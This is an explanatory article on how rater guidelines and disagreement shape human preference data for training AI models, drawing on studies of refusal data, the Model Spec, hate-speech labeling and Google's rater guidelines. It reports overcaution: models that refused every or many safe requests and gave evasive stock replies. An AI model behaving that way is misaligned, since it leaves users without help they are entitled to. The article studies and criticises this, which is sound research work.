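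The first model trained on this data refused every safe request in the researchers' test set. It also got a perfect safety score, because a model that always refuses never writes anything prohibited.

The researchers traced the problem to an omission in their instructions. They had asked raters to collect diverse answers, but had not specified how many of the safe requests should include a refusal among the four. Only a third of the safe requests came with a low-scored refusal. As a result, the data had three times as many refusals that deserved a high score as refusals that deserved a low one. The reward model learned to give a needless refusal almost the same score as a helpful answer. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

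Every score in that dataset could have been correct. The gap was in which answers raters collected, so comparing their scores with reference labels would not have exposed it. The researchers discovered it only after they had trained the model.

To repair the data, they replaced one less-than-ideal answer to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50. The next model no longer refused everything, but researchers who judged its answers found that it still refused about 15% of safe requests, compared with 2% for a model trained only to be helpful. Mu and colleagues' own method doesn't use this kind of dataset. During training, a language model checks whether short statements about each answer are true, such as that it refuses or uses judgmental language, and a needless refusal loses points immediately. The resulting model refused 3% of safe requests, but it avoided disallowed content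 in 97% of its answers, compared with 100% for the model trained on the repaired human data.

Anthropic's early assistant often met sensitive questions with stock replies such as "I can't answer that," and once a user had raised something objectionable, it could keep giving them for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to raters, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. The raters had been comparing answers on harm alone, so they followed their instructions correctly when they preferred an evasive answer, which harms nobody. The researchers wanted a model that would decline and explain why, but the instructions did not include that.

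Bai and colleagues apparently changed which models looked harmless by adding one preference to the raters' instructions. For later tests, they told raters to prefer the less evasive of two answers if both were equally harmless. Under this instruction, the harmlessness score of a model trained on the old data fell in the later stages of training, probably because the model was becoming more evasive. Its lead over a model trained only for helpfulness was also much smaller than in the earlier tests.

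Two other changes make this case less certain. The new tests used raters from a different company. Also, when Anthropic collected the original training data, it asked raters to pick the *more* harmful reply at each turn, which the researchers name as another possible cause of the evasiveness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the chosen reply continued the conversation, so these chats grew more harmful as they went on. They therefore gave the model many examples of what to avoid and few good answers to difficult questions.

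### Examples that narrow the data

Developers often add examples to make a guideline clearer, but the examples can introduce their own bias. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 tests of language understanding. Researchers had built these tests by paying people to write questions after reading instructions with about eight examples on average. Parmar and colleagues looked for repeated wording in the examples and then searched for it in the finished tests.

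On average, 72.7% of the examples in a test's instructions shared one pattern, and so did about 60% of the questions that people then wrote. In the instructions for a test called QUOREF, about 36% of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing in nearly the same words, as did about 59% of the questions in the finished test. For one part of MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, every example began with "how long," and 87.6% of the finished questions contained the phrase. People rarely used alternatives such as "for how much time" or "what is the duration."

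To check whether the pattern was simply the natural way to ask such questions, Parmar and colleagues compared questions that people had written with and without examples, for QUOREF and MC-TACO. The main pattern was much rarer without examples. Providing more examples did not necessarily help, since writers exaggerated the pattern in some tests that had used a relatively large number of them.

The narrow data also affected models. For seven of the tests, Parmar and colleagues trained small language models only on questions that followed the pattern. They used Google's T5 for six tests and Numnet+, a model specialized in numerical reasoning, for the seventh. Across the seven tests, the models averaged 55.9 out of 100 on questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the others. Training the models on all the questions shrank the gap from 13.7 points to 4.0, so most of the original gap probably came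 from the narrow training data rather than from harder test questions. Larger models of the time were less affected.

This study concerns text that people wrote. Raters choose between existing answers, so they have less opportunity to copy an example's wording, but a similar effect is plausible. If the better answer in every worked example is also the longer one, raters who read the same examples may all conclude that length matters. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each person a different random sample from a large and varied pool of examples. In rating work, this might also make raters' errors more independent, so that voting could remove more of them.

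### Rules that conflict

A guideline can leave gaps even when every rule is clear, because its rules can favor different answers. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A good answer should be accurate, refer the user to an expert and reduce anxiety. A rater who puts accuracy first may prefer an answer that mentions depression, diabetes and even a brain tumor, while one who puts reducing anxiety first may prefer an answer that advises rest. Raters have to rank the three aims themselves if the guideline doesn't.

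Buyl and colleagues call this freedom discretion, by analogy with the discretion of judges. Raters use it when principles conflict or when none clearly applies. The researchers measured it in two public collections of human preferences, Anthropic's 2022 data and PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety judgments. They concluded that raters had too much discretion and often used it arbitrarily, sometimes choosing against all the relevant principles. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that raters made many of these last choices by misreading or ignoring the principles. Either way, the principles a developer writes down can differ from the ones reflected in its data.

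According to Buyl and colleagues, reward models trained on human preferences can closely reproduce the raters' priorities, although language models trained against those reward models did not always do so. An unwritten ranking of priorities can therefore become part of the reward without anyone deciding that it should. Courts deal with discretion through review and precedent, but a preference comparison records only which answer won.

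A longer document leaves fewer gaps but does not remove them all. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested the Model Spec, OpenAI's detailed public description of how its models should behave. The researchers gave the full text to three model judges and asked whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and o3 flagged 35.5%. Agreement among the judges, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.42. The prompts deliberately forced a choice between two values, so ordinary requests would probably cause less disagreement.

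The researchers checked the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations of the text and few from oversight. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it less factual. A developer who used only one of these judges would get that judge's interpretation on every similar answer, and would see no disagreement to show that another interpretation was possible.

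The Model Spec also didn't address some differences that users would care about. When a user asked how to build self-defense tools, all the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also offered other safety advice, while others only refused. The judges rated both kinds of answer as compliant. A rater who had to choose between them would have no rule to apply and would have to decide from habit.

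In another case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Claude 4 Sonnet judged the refusal unacceptable because the Model Spec allows a model to transform user-provided text. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged it acceptable because the Model Spec also allows a model to push back politely when a request conflicts with the user's interests. Since the Model Spec supports both judgments, the reference label for this item would depend on which passage its author prioritized.

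## When is disagreement between raters not an error?

Whether a dissenting rater has made a mistake depends on what the developer wanted from the ratings. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two aims. Under the prescriptive aim, every rater sets personal opinion aside and applies the one rule in the guideline. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs such labels. Under the descriptive aim, raters give their own opinions, as in a survey, which suits a researcher who wants to know how views of hate speech differ. Röttger and colleagues think a project should openly choose one aim. Most dataset creators had not done so, and their labels therefore neither applied one belief consistently nor recorded a range of beliefs that anyone could interpret.

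### One set of posts, three sets of instructions

Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20. Every rater labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Group | Question | Further instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
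| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group had to apply criteria, but its raters agreed with each other no more than people giving their own opinions did. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts divided their raters. The control raters had only a short definition, so they probably relied on their personal views. The experiment did not check whether the prescriptive group applied the rule correctly.

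If 12 of 20 raters call a post hateful and eight do not, what the split means depends on the aim of the labeling. If the aim is prescriptive, either at least eight raters misapplied the rule or the guideline does not settle the case, and the developer has something to fix. If the aim is descriptive, the 60–40 split is the result, and a majority vote would discard the view of the eight. A low kappa then measures how divided people are. Some of the 20 may still have misread the post or clicked the wrong button, but you can't tell from kappa how many did.

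A survey also needs far more raters than most AI projects use. Röttger and colleagues estimate that getting a representative sample of views takes dozens or even hundreds of people per item, and they cite a study that collected judgments from 641 people on only 15 texts. NVIDIA's datasets have three to five raters per answer, which is too few to show what a population thinks.

### What raters of AI answers disagree about

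In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. They included the high-disagreement pairs that NVIDIA had left out of the public version of HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026).

A pair of answers counted as diverging if raters chose different winners and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Some raters strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

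The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes. A pair could have several, so the shares add up to more than 100%. They did not sort the causes by remedy, but their examples suggest which ones a guideline could deal with:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Could a better guideline remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% | Yes |
| Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | Yes |
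| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% | Yes |
| Whether the model should say it is unable to help | 4% | 4% | Yes |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | Partly |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% | No |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% | No |
| An unclear request | 20% | 22% | No |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% | No |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | No |

A guideline can resolve disagreements about when a model should refuse, because the developer has to make that decision and raters can apply it once it is written down. A guideline can also require fact-checking and state how much an error counts, although raters will still miss some errors. A rule that shorter answers are better would make the labels agree, but people who wanted the longer answer would still want it. A guideline also can't tell raters what a user meant. For example, one prompt in HelpSteer2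 asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). In one answer the model described itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. A guideline could at most tell raters to call such a pair a tie.

In both datasets, the most common causes of disagreement are ones that a guideline could not remove. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater error. But they inferred the causes from the answers, and two answers can differ in length even if length didn't decide any rater's choice. When three of the researchers each coded the same 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.59 and 0.58. A single judgment per rater also isn't enough to tell someone who reliably prefers short answers from someone who chose at random.

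Disagreement between raters tends to disappear during training, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one answer about as strongly on divided pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every rater's label. A model judge picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73.1% of the pairs with a clear shared preference. The researchers also built a reward model that predicts a spread of scores as well as an average. It was only modestly better at detecting divided pairs, scoring 0.615 on MultiPref, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1.

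### When raters disagree with themselves

A rater who has a settled opinion or applies a fixed rule should give the same content roughly the same score twice. Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether raters did this in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful prompts were. The researchers compared the scores each person gave to very similar content, and counted a difference of at least 15 points out of 100 as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 comparisons (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

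The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because the prompts in four of the seven pairs behind it differed in meaning. For the three equivalent pairs, the two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons and by more than 30 points in 17%. One rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version.

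Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research to explain such ratings. Some are "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no opinion but reply because someone asked. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Others are "constructed preferences", which people form when asked, based on whatever seems important at the time. One person scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Inattention could explain some of these cases, though the researchers report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

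People are also inconsistent about what they want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 wrote to questions the participants had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time: 73.9% where they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but a misread rule is unlikely to explain the changed choices, since participants only had to say which answer they would prefer to receive.

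*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) compared how often raters disagree with one another and with themselves. Sixteen crowdworkers labeled 50 items for each of four language tasks, then did it again two weeks later. They matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and one another's 66.7% of the time. The researchers had picked items that divided earlier raters, so both figures would probably be higher for ordinary items. Even so, much of what looks like disagreement between people also occurs within one person.

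### Noise to remove or views to keep

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that measures such as practice rounds, short tasks and clear guidelines can remove much of the disagreement between raters by reducing errors. If raters differ over something observable, such as how often a name appears in a document, someone has probably made a mistake or the instructions are unclear. They do not extend this argument to judgments such as whether language is sexist, where raters have to draw on their own beliefs.

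*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) offers evidence that task design affects disagreement even in judgments of quality. In the study, 33 computer science students judged 720 pairs of AI answers in two formats, scoring each answer separately and choosing between the two. Most pairs that caused large disagreements in one format did not do so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item. But random error would produce the same pattern, and the students' own preferences matched across the two formats only 60% of the time.

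*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) objects to the word "disagreement" because it implies that two views cannot both hold. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out that a rater from the community a text discusses may understand it better than the majority does, yet look like an outlier. Filters that keep only the most similar ratings, as HelpSteer2's did, could remove that rater's ratings. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* also cites a review in which practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise.

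Pushing for agreement can produce labels that few people would accept. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA research team that classified violence on television and concentrated on getting its raters to agree. Its raters did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Choosing a single winner can also hide that raters would accept several answers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They recruited 20 Malaysians and had three of them mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. On 79% of 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers.

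That figure is weaker evidence of different perspectives than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random acceptance at that rate would still have given about 80% of prompts two or more majority-accepted answers. The participants' written reasons, some of which reflected coherent local or cultural views, are better evidence.

Experts disagree too. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each pair of AI-written research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was higher on law (0.50) than on the arts (0.35), as one would expect if taste causes some of the disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) attributes its experts' disagreement to their different frameworks and norms.

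*VariErr NLI* (2024) is the most direct attempt to separate errors from legitimate differences, and it found evidence of both. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had four raters decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explain each label. At least a month later, the raters judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. One rater rejected their own earlier explanation, which claimed that newspaper inserts could cost as much as $5, although the text said "5 or 6 cents".

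Raters withdrew all support for at least one of their labels on 37.6% of the 500 items. After the researchers removed those labels, the items still had an average of 1.5 different labels each, down from about 1.8. The items came from a set chosen because earlier raters had disagreed, so errors and defensible differences may both be rarer in other data. Seeing other people's explanations may also have changed some raters' minds.

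### How a project can tell which kind it has

A single round of forced choices cannot settle the matter. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that the same split can come from very different groups of raters. An even split, for example, has three extreme explanations:

| Explanation | Raters contradict one another | Raters contradict themselves | Raters choose "no preference" if allowed |
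|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the answers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps hold firm views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeating the question to the same raters identifies the firm camps, and a "no preference" option identifies the people who have no view. With two possible answers, the calculation is simple:

$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

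When Abercrombie and colleagues had people label posts as offensive or not, raters disagreed with one another 31.7% of the time and with their own earlier labels 25.6% of the time. Subtracting the raters' own inconsistency leaves 6.1 points, so only about a fifth of the disagreement between raters was lasting. This estimate assumes that raters' second judgments don't depend on remembering their first. If raters do remember, they look more consistent than they are, and the estimate of lasting disagreement is too high. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data.

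Lasting disagreement can still be an error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, imagine two raters judging the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. One marks it true twice and the other marks it false twice. Their disagreement is stable, but the second rater is wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will also pass a consistency check. Abercrombie and colleagues tried to validate a grid that sorted items by the two kinds of agreement, but it did not match expert judgments of which items were subjective or ambiguous. The experts also agreed little with each other on those judgments, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47.

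A pilot therefore needs raters' reasons as well as their repeated choices:

1. **Choose the aim.** Decide whether raters who understand a rule but disagree with it should apply it anyway. If so, the aim is prescriptive. If not, it is descriptive.
2. **Repeat some items.** Have several raters judge the same items, with a "no preference" option. Bring some items back days or weeks later, hiding the earlier answers.
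3. **Compare the two rates.** If raters contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict one another, most of the disagreement is noise. Making the task easier or adding raters may help. If many choose "no preference", record a tie.
4. **Ask for reasons where differences last.** A reason that gets a checkable fact wrong points to an error. If raters understand a word differently, define it and run those items again.
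5. **Act on what remains.** Differences that survive a clear definition and a check of the facts are probably differences of view. Under the prescriptive aim, the developer has to choose between them and write the choice into the guideline. Under the descriptive aim, it should keep the full spread of answers.

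## Do more detailed written instructions improve judgments?

Webber, Toth and Desamito (2012), in *Effect of written instructions on assessor agreement*, found that more detailed instructions did not significantly increase how often raters agreed with one another or how often they matched the official labels.

The raters were two final-year high-school students, apparently the paper's two co-authors. They judged whether documents were relevant to a request for evidence in a research exercise modeled on a lawsuit. For some documents they had only a one-sentence topic statement, which called for anything about plans or efforts to alter, destroy, keep or shred documents or other evidence. For others they had a five-page guideline. The senior lawyer who made the final decisions on relevance had written it after working with teams in the exercise for dozens of hours. It divided the topic into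 numbered criteria, such as the non-routine removal of a document's content, and included samples of relevant text, such as a question about a storage facility near Sacramento.

The students judged about 234 documents under each set of instructions. Half of the documents were relevant, and most were ones whose original label a team had appealed, so they were probably hard. Afterwards the students went through batches from both sets again, this time together. Webber reported these kappas:

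| Instructions | Between the students | First student and official labels | Second student and official labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic statement | 0.519 | 0.454 | 0.710 |
| Five-page guideline | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.637 |
| Topic statement, reviewed again together | 0.992 | 0.677 | 0.686 |
| Five-page guideline, reviewed again together | 0.950 | 0.665 | 0.674 |

With the longer guideline, one student moved closer to the official labels and the other moved further away. Their average went from 0.58 to 0.60.

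The joint review raised the students' kappa with each other to almost 1 but left their kappa with the official labels near 0.67. Only the first student improved significantly, and Webber suspected that this student had simply been drawn toward the other student's view.

An earlier trial on a different topic, with about 80 documents per condition, provided no more evidence that detailed instructions help. Both students' kappa with the official labels was lower under the detailed guideline (0.439 versus 0.557 for one student, and 0.294 versus 0.417 for the other), but neither difference was statistically significant.

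Webber limits the conclusion to this topic, these instructions and these two raters. The main experiment was also designed to detect a kappa difference of about 0.23, which is large, so it is decent evidence against a big improvement but could easily have missed a modest one.

Webber offers two possible explanations. The lawyer may not have been able to put an idea of relevance fully into writing, or people may not be able to keep so many instructions in mind. The topic statement may also have already answered most of the questions that five pages of instructions could. Detailed guidelines clearly did not guarantee accuracy among professionals either. Professional reviewers with legal training, who also worked from the lawyer's written guidelines, had a kappa of only 0.320 with the lawyer's final labels. This doesn't prove that the students were better, because the figure covers the whole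 collection, where relevant documents were probably rarer, which lowers kappa by itself.

### When one more sentence helps

The data in *Confusing the Crowd* (Wu and Quinn, 2017) are weaker evidence that more specific instructions increase accuracy than the paper's reputation suggests. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites it in support of that claim.

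Wu and Quinn paid 120 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to extract information from a picture and enter it in a form. The task included shortening a web address. They wrote eight versions of the instructions and gave each to 15 workers. The control version broke seven common pieces of advice about writing instructions, and each of the other versions followed just one of them.

The version that named the tool to use scored 30 percentage points above the control, and the version with examples scored 20 points above it. With so few workers, a version had to differ from the control by 32 points to count as significantly different, so none did. Both versions did beat the one that only made sure each question could be answered independently of the rest, by 50 and 40 points. That version had scored 20 points *below* the control, which accounts for much of the gap. (Wu and Quinn report a third significant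 difference, but it doesn't fit their own table.)

The pattern still makes sense, because many workers mistakenly entered the full web address, and the two most accurate versions were the ones that dealt with this step. They added little text to do so: the control had 89 words, and the seven versions other than the longest averaged about 91. The longest had 199 words and explained what would get work rejected. Its accuracy was within a few points of the control's, but the share of workers who took the job after previewing it was 45 points lower. Wu and Quinn put this down to length.

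Several differences could explain why extra detail looks more useful here than in the legal experiment:

- **What raters lacked.** A worker who doesn't know how to shorten a web address is missing one fact, and a sentence can supply it. The students were missing a lawyer's sense of where relevance ends. (Huynh and colleagues also interpret the result as being about raters' knowledge, although Wu and Quinn did not measure what their workers knew.)
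- **The task.** A web address is either shortened or not. The students were judging documents that had already divided other people.
- **The kind of detail.** Naming a tool tells workers what to do next. A list of criteria leaves raters to decide whether each document meets them.

Judging AI outputs involves both kinds of work. Following the instruction "Search for each date in the answer before you score it" is like the web address task, and following "prefer the more helpful answer" is like the relevance task.

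Detail can also matter when raters have to apply a contested concept. A detailed guideline raised agreement far more in Röttger and colleagues' hate-speech experiment than in the legal experiment, but they did not check whether raters applied the guideline correctly.

For model judges, the effect of more detail seems to depend on the model. Huynh and colleagues added background and three sample essays to rubrics for scoring student writing. On one essay question, the correlation between GPT-4o's and humans' rankings of the essays for their ideas rose from 0.474 to 0.552, while Llama 3.1 70B's correlation with the human ranking stayed at 0.552. Both models date from 2024. More complex rubrics tended to lower agreement with people.

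### Google's 182 pages

Google has long relied on very detailed guidelines for the people who rate its search results. The September 2025 edition, *General Guidelines* (2025), is 182 pages long and includes examples for rating AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with search results. That edition was still current in October 2026, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026).

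The first part, 85 pages long, covers the quality of a web page on a scale from Lowest to Highest. The second covers what a person typing a given query probably wants. The third covers how well a result meets that need, on a scale from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets. Appendices explain the rating software and list changes to the text.

About a third of the pages on page quality are rated examples, grouped by score. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), a short public overview, gives a rated example for the third part. A person in Anaheim, California, searches for "batman" and gets a result about Batman, a city in Turkey. The result fails to meet the need because almost nobody searching from Anaheim would want it.

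Raters judge page quality in a fixed order. They work out what the page is for, then check whether it is harmful or deceptive. If it is, they give it the lowest score immediately. Otherwise, they weigh its content, its reputation and its creator's expertise. Under the rules for mixed cases, a page with strong good features and mild bad ones gets a Medium. This structure may partly answer Webber's worry about memory, since a rater needs only a few of the 182 pages for any one decision.

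The guidelines also tell raters not to rely on personal opinions, religious beliefs or political views, and to represent the cultural standards of the place they rate for. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, the aim is mostly prescriptive.

About 16,000 raters worked for outside companies in 2023, and each must pass a test on the guidelines. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, told a US court that year that raters had to "understand it, internalize it, and take a test on it." Even Google doesn't consider reading the guidelines enough, and they list practice as the most important of the three things a page-quality rater needs.

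Google's guidelines are only slightly longer than they were a decade ago. According to Rijo, they had 160 pages in 2015, 170 in March 2024 and 181 in January 2025, when Google added definitions of newer kinds of spam and of generative AI. In November 2023, Google also simplified the definitions on the scale for meeting users' needs and removed outdated and redundant examples (Google, 2023).

At three minutes a page, a rater would need about nine hours to read the 182-page guideline once, and 16,000 raters would need roughly 146,000 hours in total. Google's overview describes the test but gives no figure for how accurate raters are after passing it. Google's experience therefore shows that a company can keep a very long guideline in use for years, but not that raters judge better with 182 pages than they would with 40.

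### Finding gaps before rating starts

A longer guideline helps only if the added text covers cases that raters would otherwise get wrong. The developer has to find those cases, and rereading the guideline is a poor way to do it. Wu and Quinn showed workers screenshots of the instructions for 135 real tasks, and the workers rated the instructions 4.1 out of 5 on average for vocabulary, layout and how well they specified the data wanted. Wu and Quinn had expected much lower ratings, and suggested that some problems might appear only when people did the tasks.

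In a pilot, a few raters judge a small batch and note every point where they had to guess. The developer then revises the guideline before paying for the remaining judgments. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2022) describes how the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, repeats this process. Trusted raters label a sample, review disagreements and odd cases, agree on how to resolve them, and update the guideline before starting again.

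Pradhan and colleagues also describe a method by Bragg and Weld for deciding what to do with an item that divides raters. If the guideline already settles the item, the item is merely difficult and can become a training example; otherwise, the guideline needs to change. This distinction prevents the common mistake of wasting effort on new text for cases the guideline already covers.

But a pilot can expose only the cases that happen to be in its sample. If an awkward kind of request makes up one item in 200, a random pilot of 100 items has a 61% chance of containing none. Pradhan and colleagues therefore asked workers to go looking for trouble. Their method has three stages:

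1. **Find.** Workers read a short instruction, such as "Is there a dog in this image?", search the web for images that it leaves unclear, and give each one a short tag, such as "toy dog".
2. **Resolve.** The person who commissioned the work marks some of these images as a yes or a no.
3. **Label.** Other workers do the actual task, with the decisions added to the instructions.

Workers found gaps that the researchers had not thought of. One sent a photo of a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog", and the researchers learned that the phrase also means a small breed. Another sent a picture of a man that looked like spam but showed the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. When workers could see what earlier workers had found, 93% of 15 submissions were plausible ambiguities, compared with 60% when people searched alone, although only about a third were distinct and likely to be useful.

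The researchers then tested the added decisions on six labeling tasks, with nine workers per condition. The middle column below shows the average across the six tasks. The last column shows the results for the hardest task, "Is there a fake dog in this image?", where the intended answer was yes only for animals that resemble dogs, such as wolves.

| Added to the question | Average accuracy, six tasks | "Fake dog" task |
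|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 47.8% |
| Randomly chosen examples | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| Images of ambiguous cases | 85.8% | 68.5% |
| Tags for ambiguous cases | 89.3% | 79.0% |
| Images and tags | 88.6% | 81.8% |

These are gains in accuracy, not just agreement, and they came from adding a few words per case. They are probably larger than a real project would see, because the researchers started with deliberately terse questions and sometimes chose an unusual meaning, which left a lot of misunderstanding to correct. Covering some cases may also have slightly reduced accuracy on others. In one task, accuracy on types of ambiguity that the additions didn't cover was 80.0% with tags and 88.9% with no additions, though with so few workers this difference could be chance.

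### Deciding by precedent

In the second stage of this method, someone with authority decides hard cases, and later raters follow those decisions as precedent. In the legal exercise, the senior lawyer's rulings on appealed labels also served as precedent.

A ruling is more useful when it includes a reason. Raters told only that a robot dog does not count as a dog may not know whether that's because it is a machine or because it isn't alive, so they can't tell what to do with a statue. The tag "inanimate object" covers both the robot and the statue. This may be why tags alone beat images alone in all six of Pradhan and colleagues' tasks. A log of precedents should therefore record the item, the decision and the feature it was based on.

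Precedents also go out of date, which is one reason Google deletes examples as well as adding them. If a new ruling reverses an old one, someone has to find and correct the labels made under the old one.

### Using models to test the rules

Language models can now help find defects in guidelines before rating starts. Ruan and colleagues, who catalogued defects in published guidelines, made an early attempt at this in 2024. They also had GPT-3.5 write 239 guidelines, and more than half were defective. Compared with guidelines written by people, the model's were more likely to be needlessly rigid but less likely to ignore unusual cases.

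Work on stronger models has focused on documents that set out how an AI model should behave. These documents closely resemble rater guidelines because both are rules in ordinary prose that someone must apply to unforeseen cases. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, searched OpenAI's Model Spec for pairs of rules that no answer could satisfy together.

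They first used a model to split the text into 405 rules, each listed with when it applies, what it requires, and any exceptions or examples from elsewhere in the document. Comparing every pair would have taken more than 80,000 checks, so they sorted rules on related topics into 32 groups. Claude Opus 5 then examined each group. To report a conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation in which both rules applied, argue that no answer could satisfy both, and explain why the exceptions and examples didn't resolve the conflict.

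This search produced 13 candidate conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. It cost $55.62, or $11.12 per confirmed conflict. In one conflict, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", for a program to process. Under one rule, the model should transform such text without comment, but under another it should point out false premises. Xie and colleagues sent the five conflicts to OpenAI, which responded positively and began internal discussions.

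Most of the difference came from the requirements for reporting a conflict. When the researchers dropped them and just asked the model for conflicts within the same groups, it reported 221, only three of them real. When they gave it the whole document in one prompt, it reported 16, none of them real. It often flagged a tension between two passages but missed a nearby exception that resolved it. A developer who pastes a guideline into a chatbot and asks for contradictions may well get a similar list of false conflicts.

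Zhang and colleagues, whose model judges disagreed about the same document, generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values and compared the answers of twelve models. Answers violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. A guideline's author can therefore use disagreement between models to find the passages that need work.

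Xie and colleagues object that models may disagree about clear text because their developers trained them differently, and that a real conflict stays hidden if every model resolves it in the same way. Their own method looks for contradictions, so it would miss an undefined word or a case that no rule covers. A developer could use both methods, but neither study tested whether human raters judged better after someone repaired the text.

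### One rule, four drafts

Another conflict that Xie and colleagues confirmed shows how a rule for raters might develop. A user pastes in a script, asks for explanatory comments and wants only code back. The script has a syntax error. Answer A adds the comments and leaves the error. Answer B adds the comments and fixes it. Suppose the developer wants raters to choose B, and tries out successive drafts of a rule:

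| Draft | Rule | What a trial might show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefer the answer that best follows the user's request. | Raters split. Some think the user asked only for comments, and others that anyone who shares code wants it to run. |
| 2 | Prefer the answer that changes only what the user asked to change. | Raters agree on A. |
| 3 | As in draft 2, but if the code cannot run, prefer an answer that also makes the smallest repair needed and marks it in a code comment. | Raters agree on B. Then a script turns up that runs but calculates a tax wrongly, and they split again. |
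| 4 | As in draft 3. If the code runs but gives wrong results, prefer an answer that leaves it alone and points out the error in a comment. If the user forbids other changes, that comes first. | Raters apply the rule to new scripts as the developer intended. |

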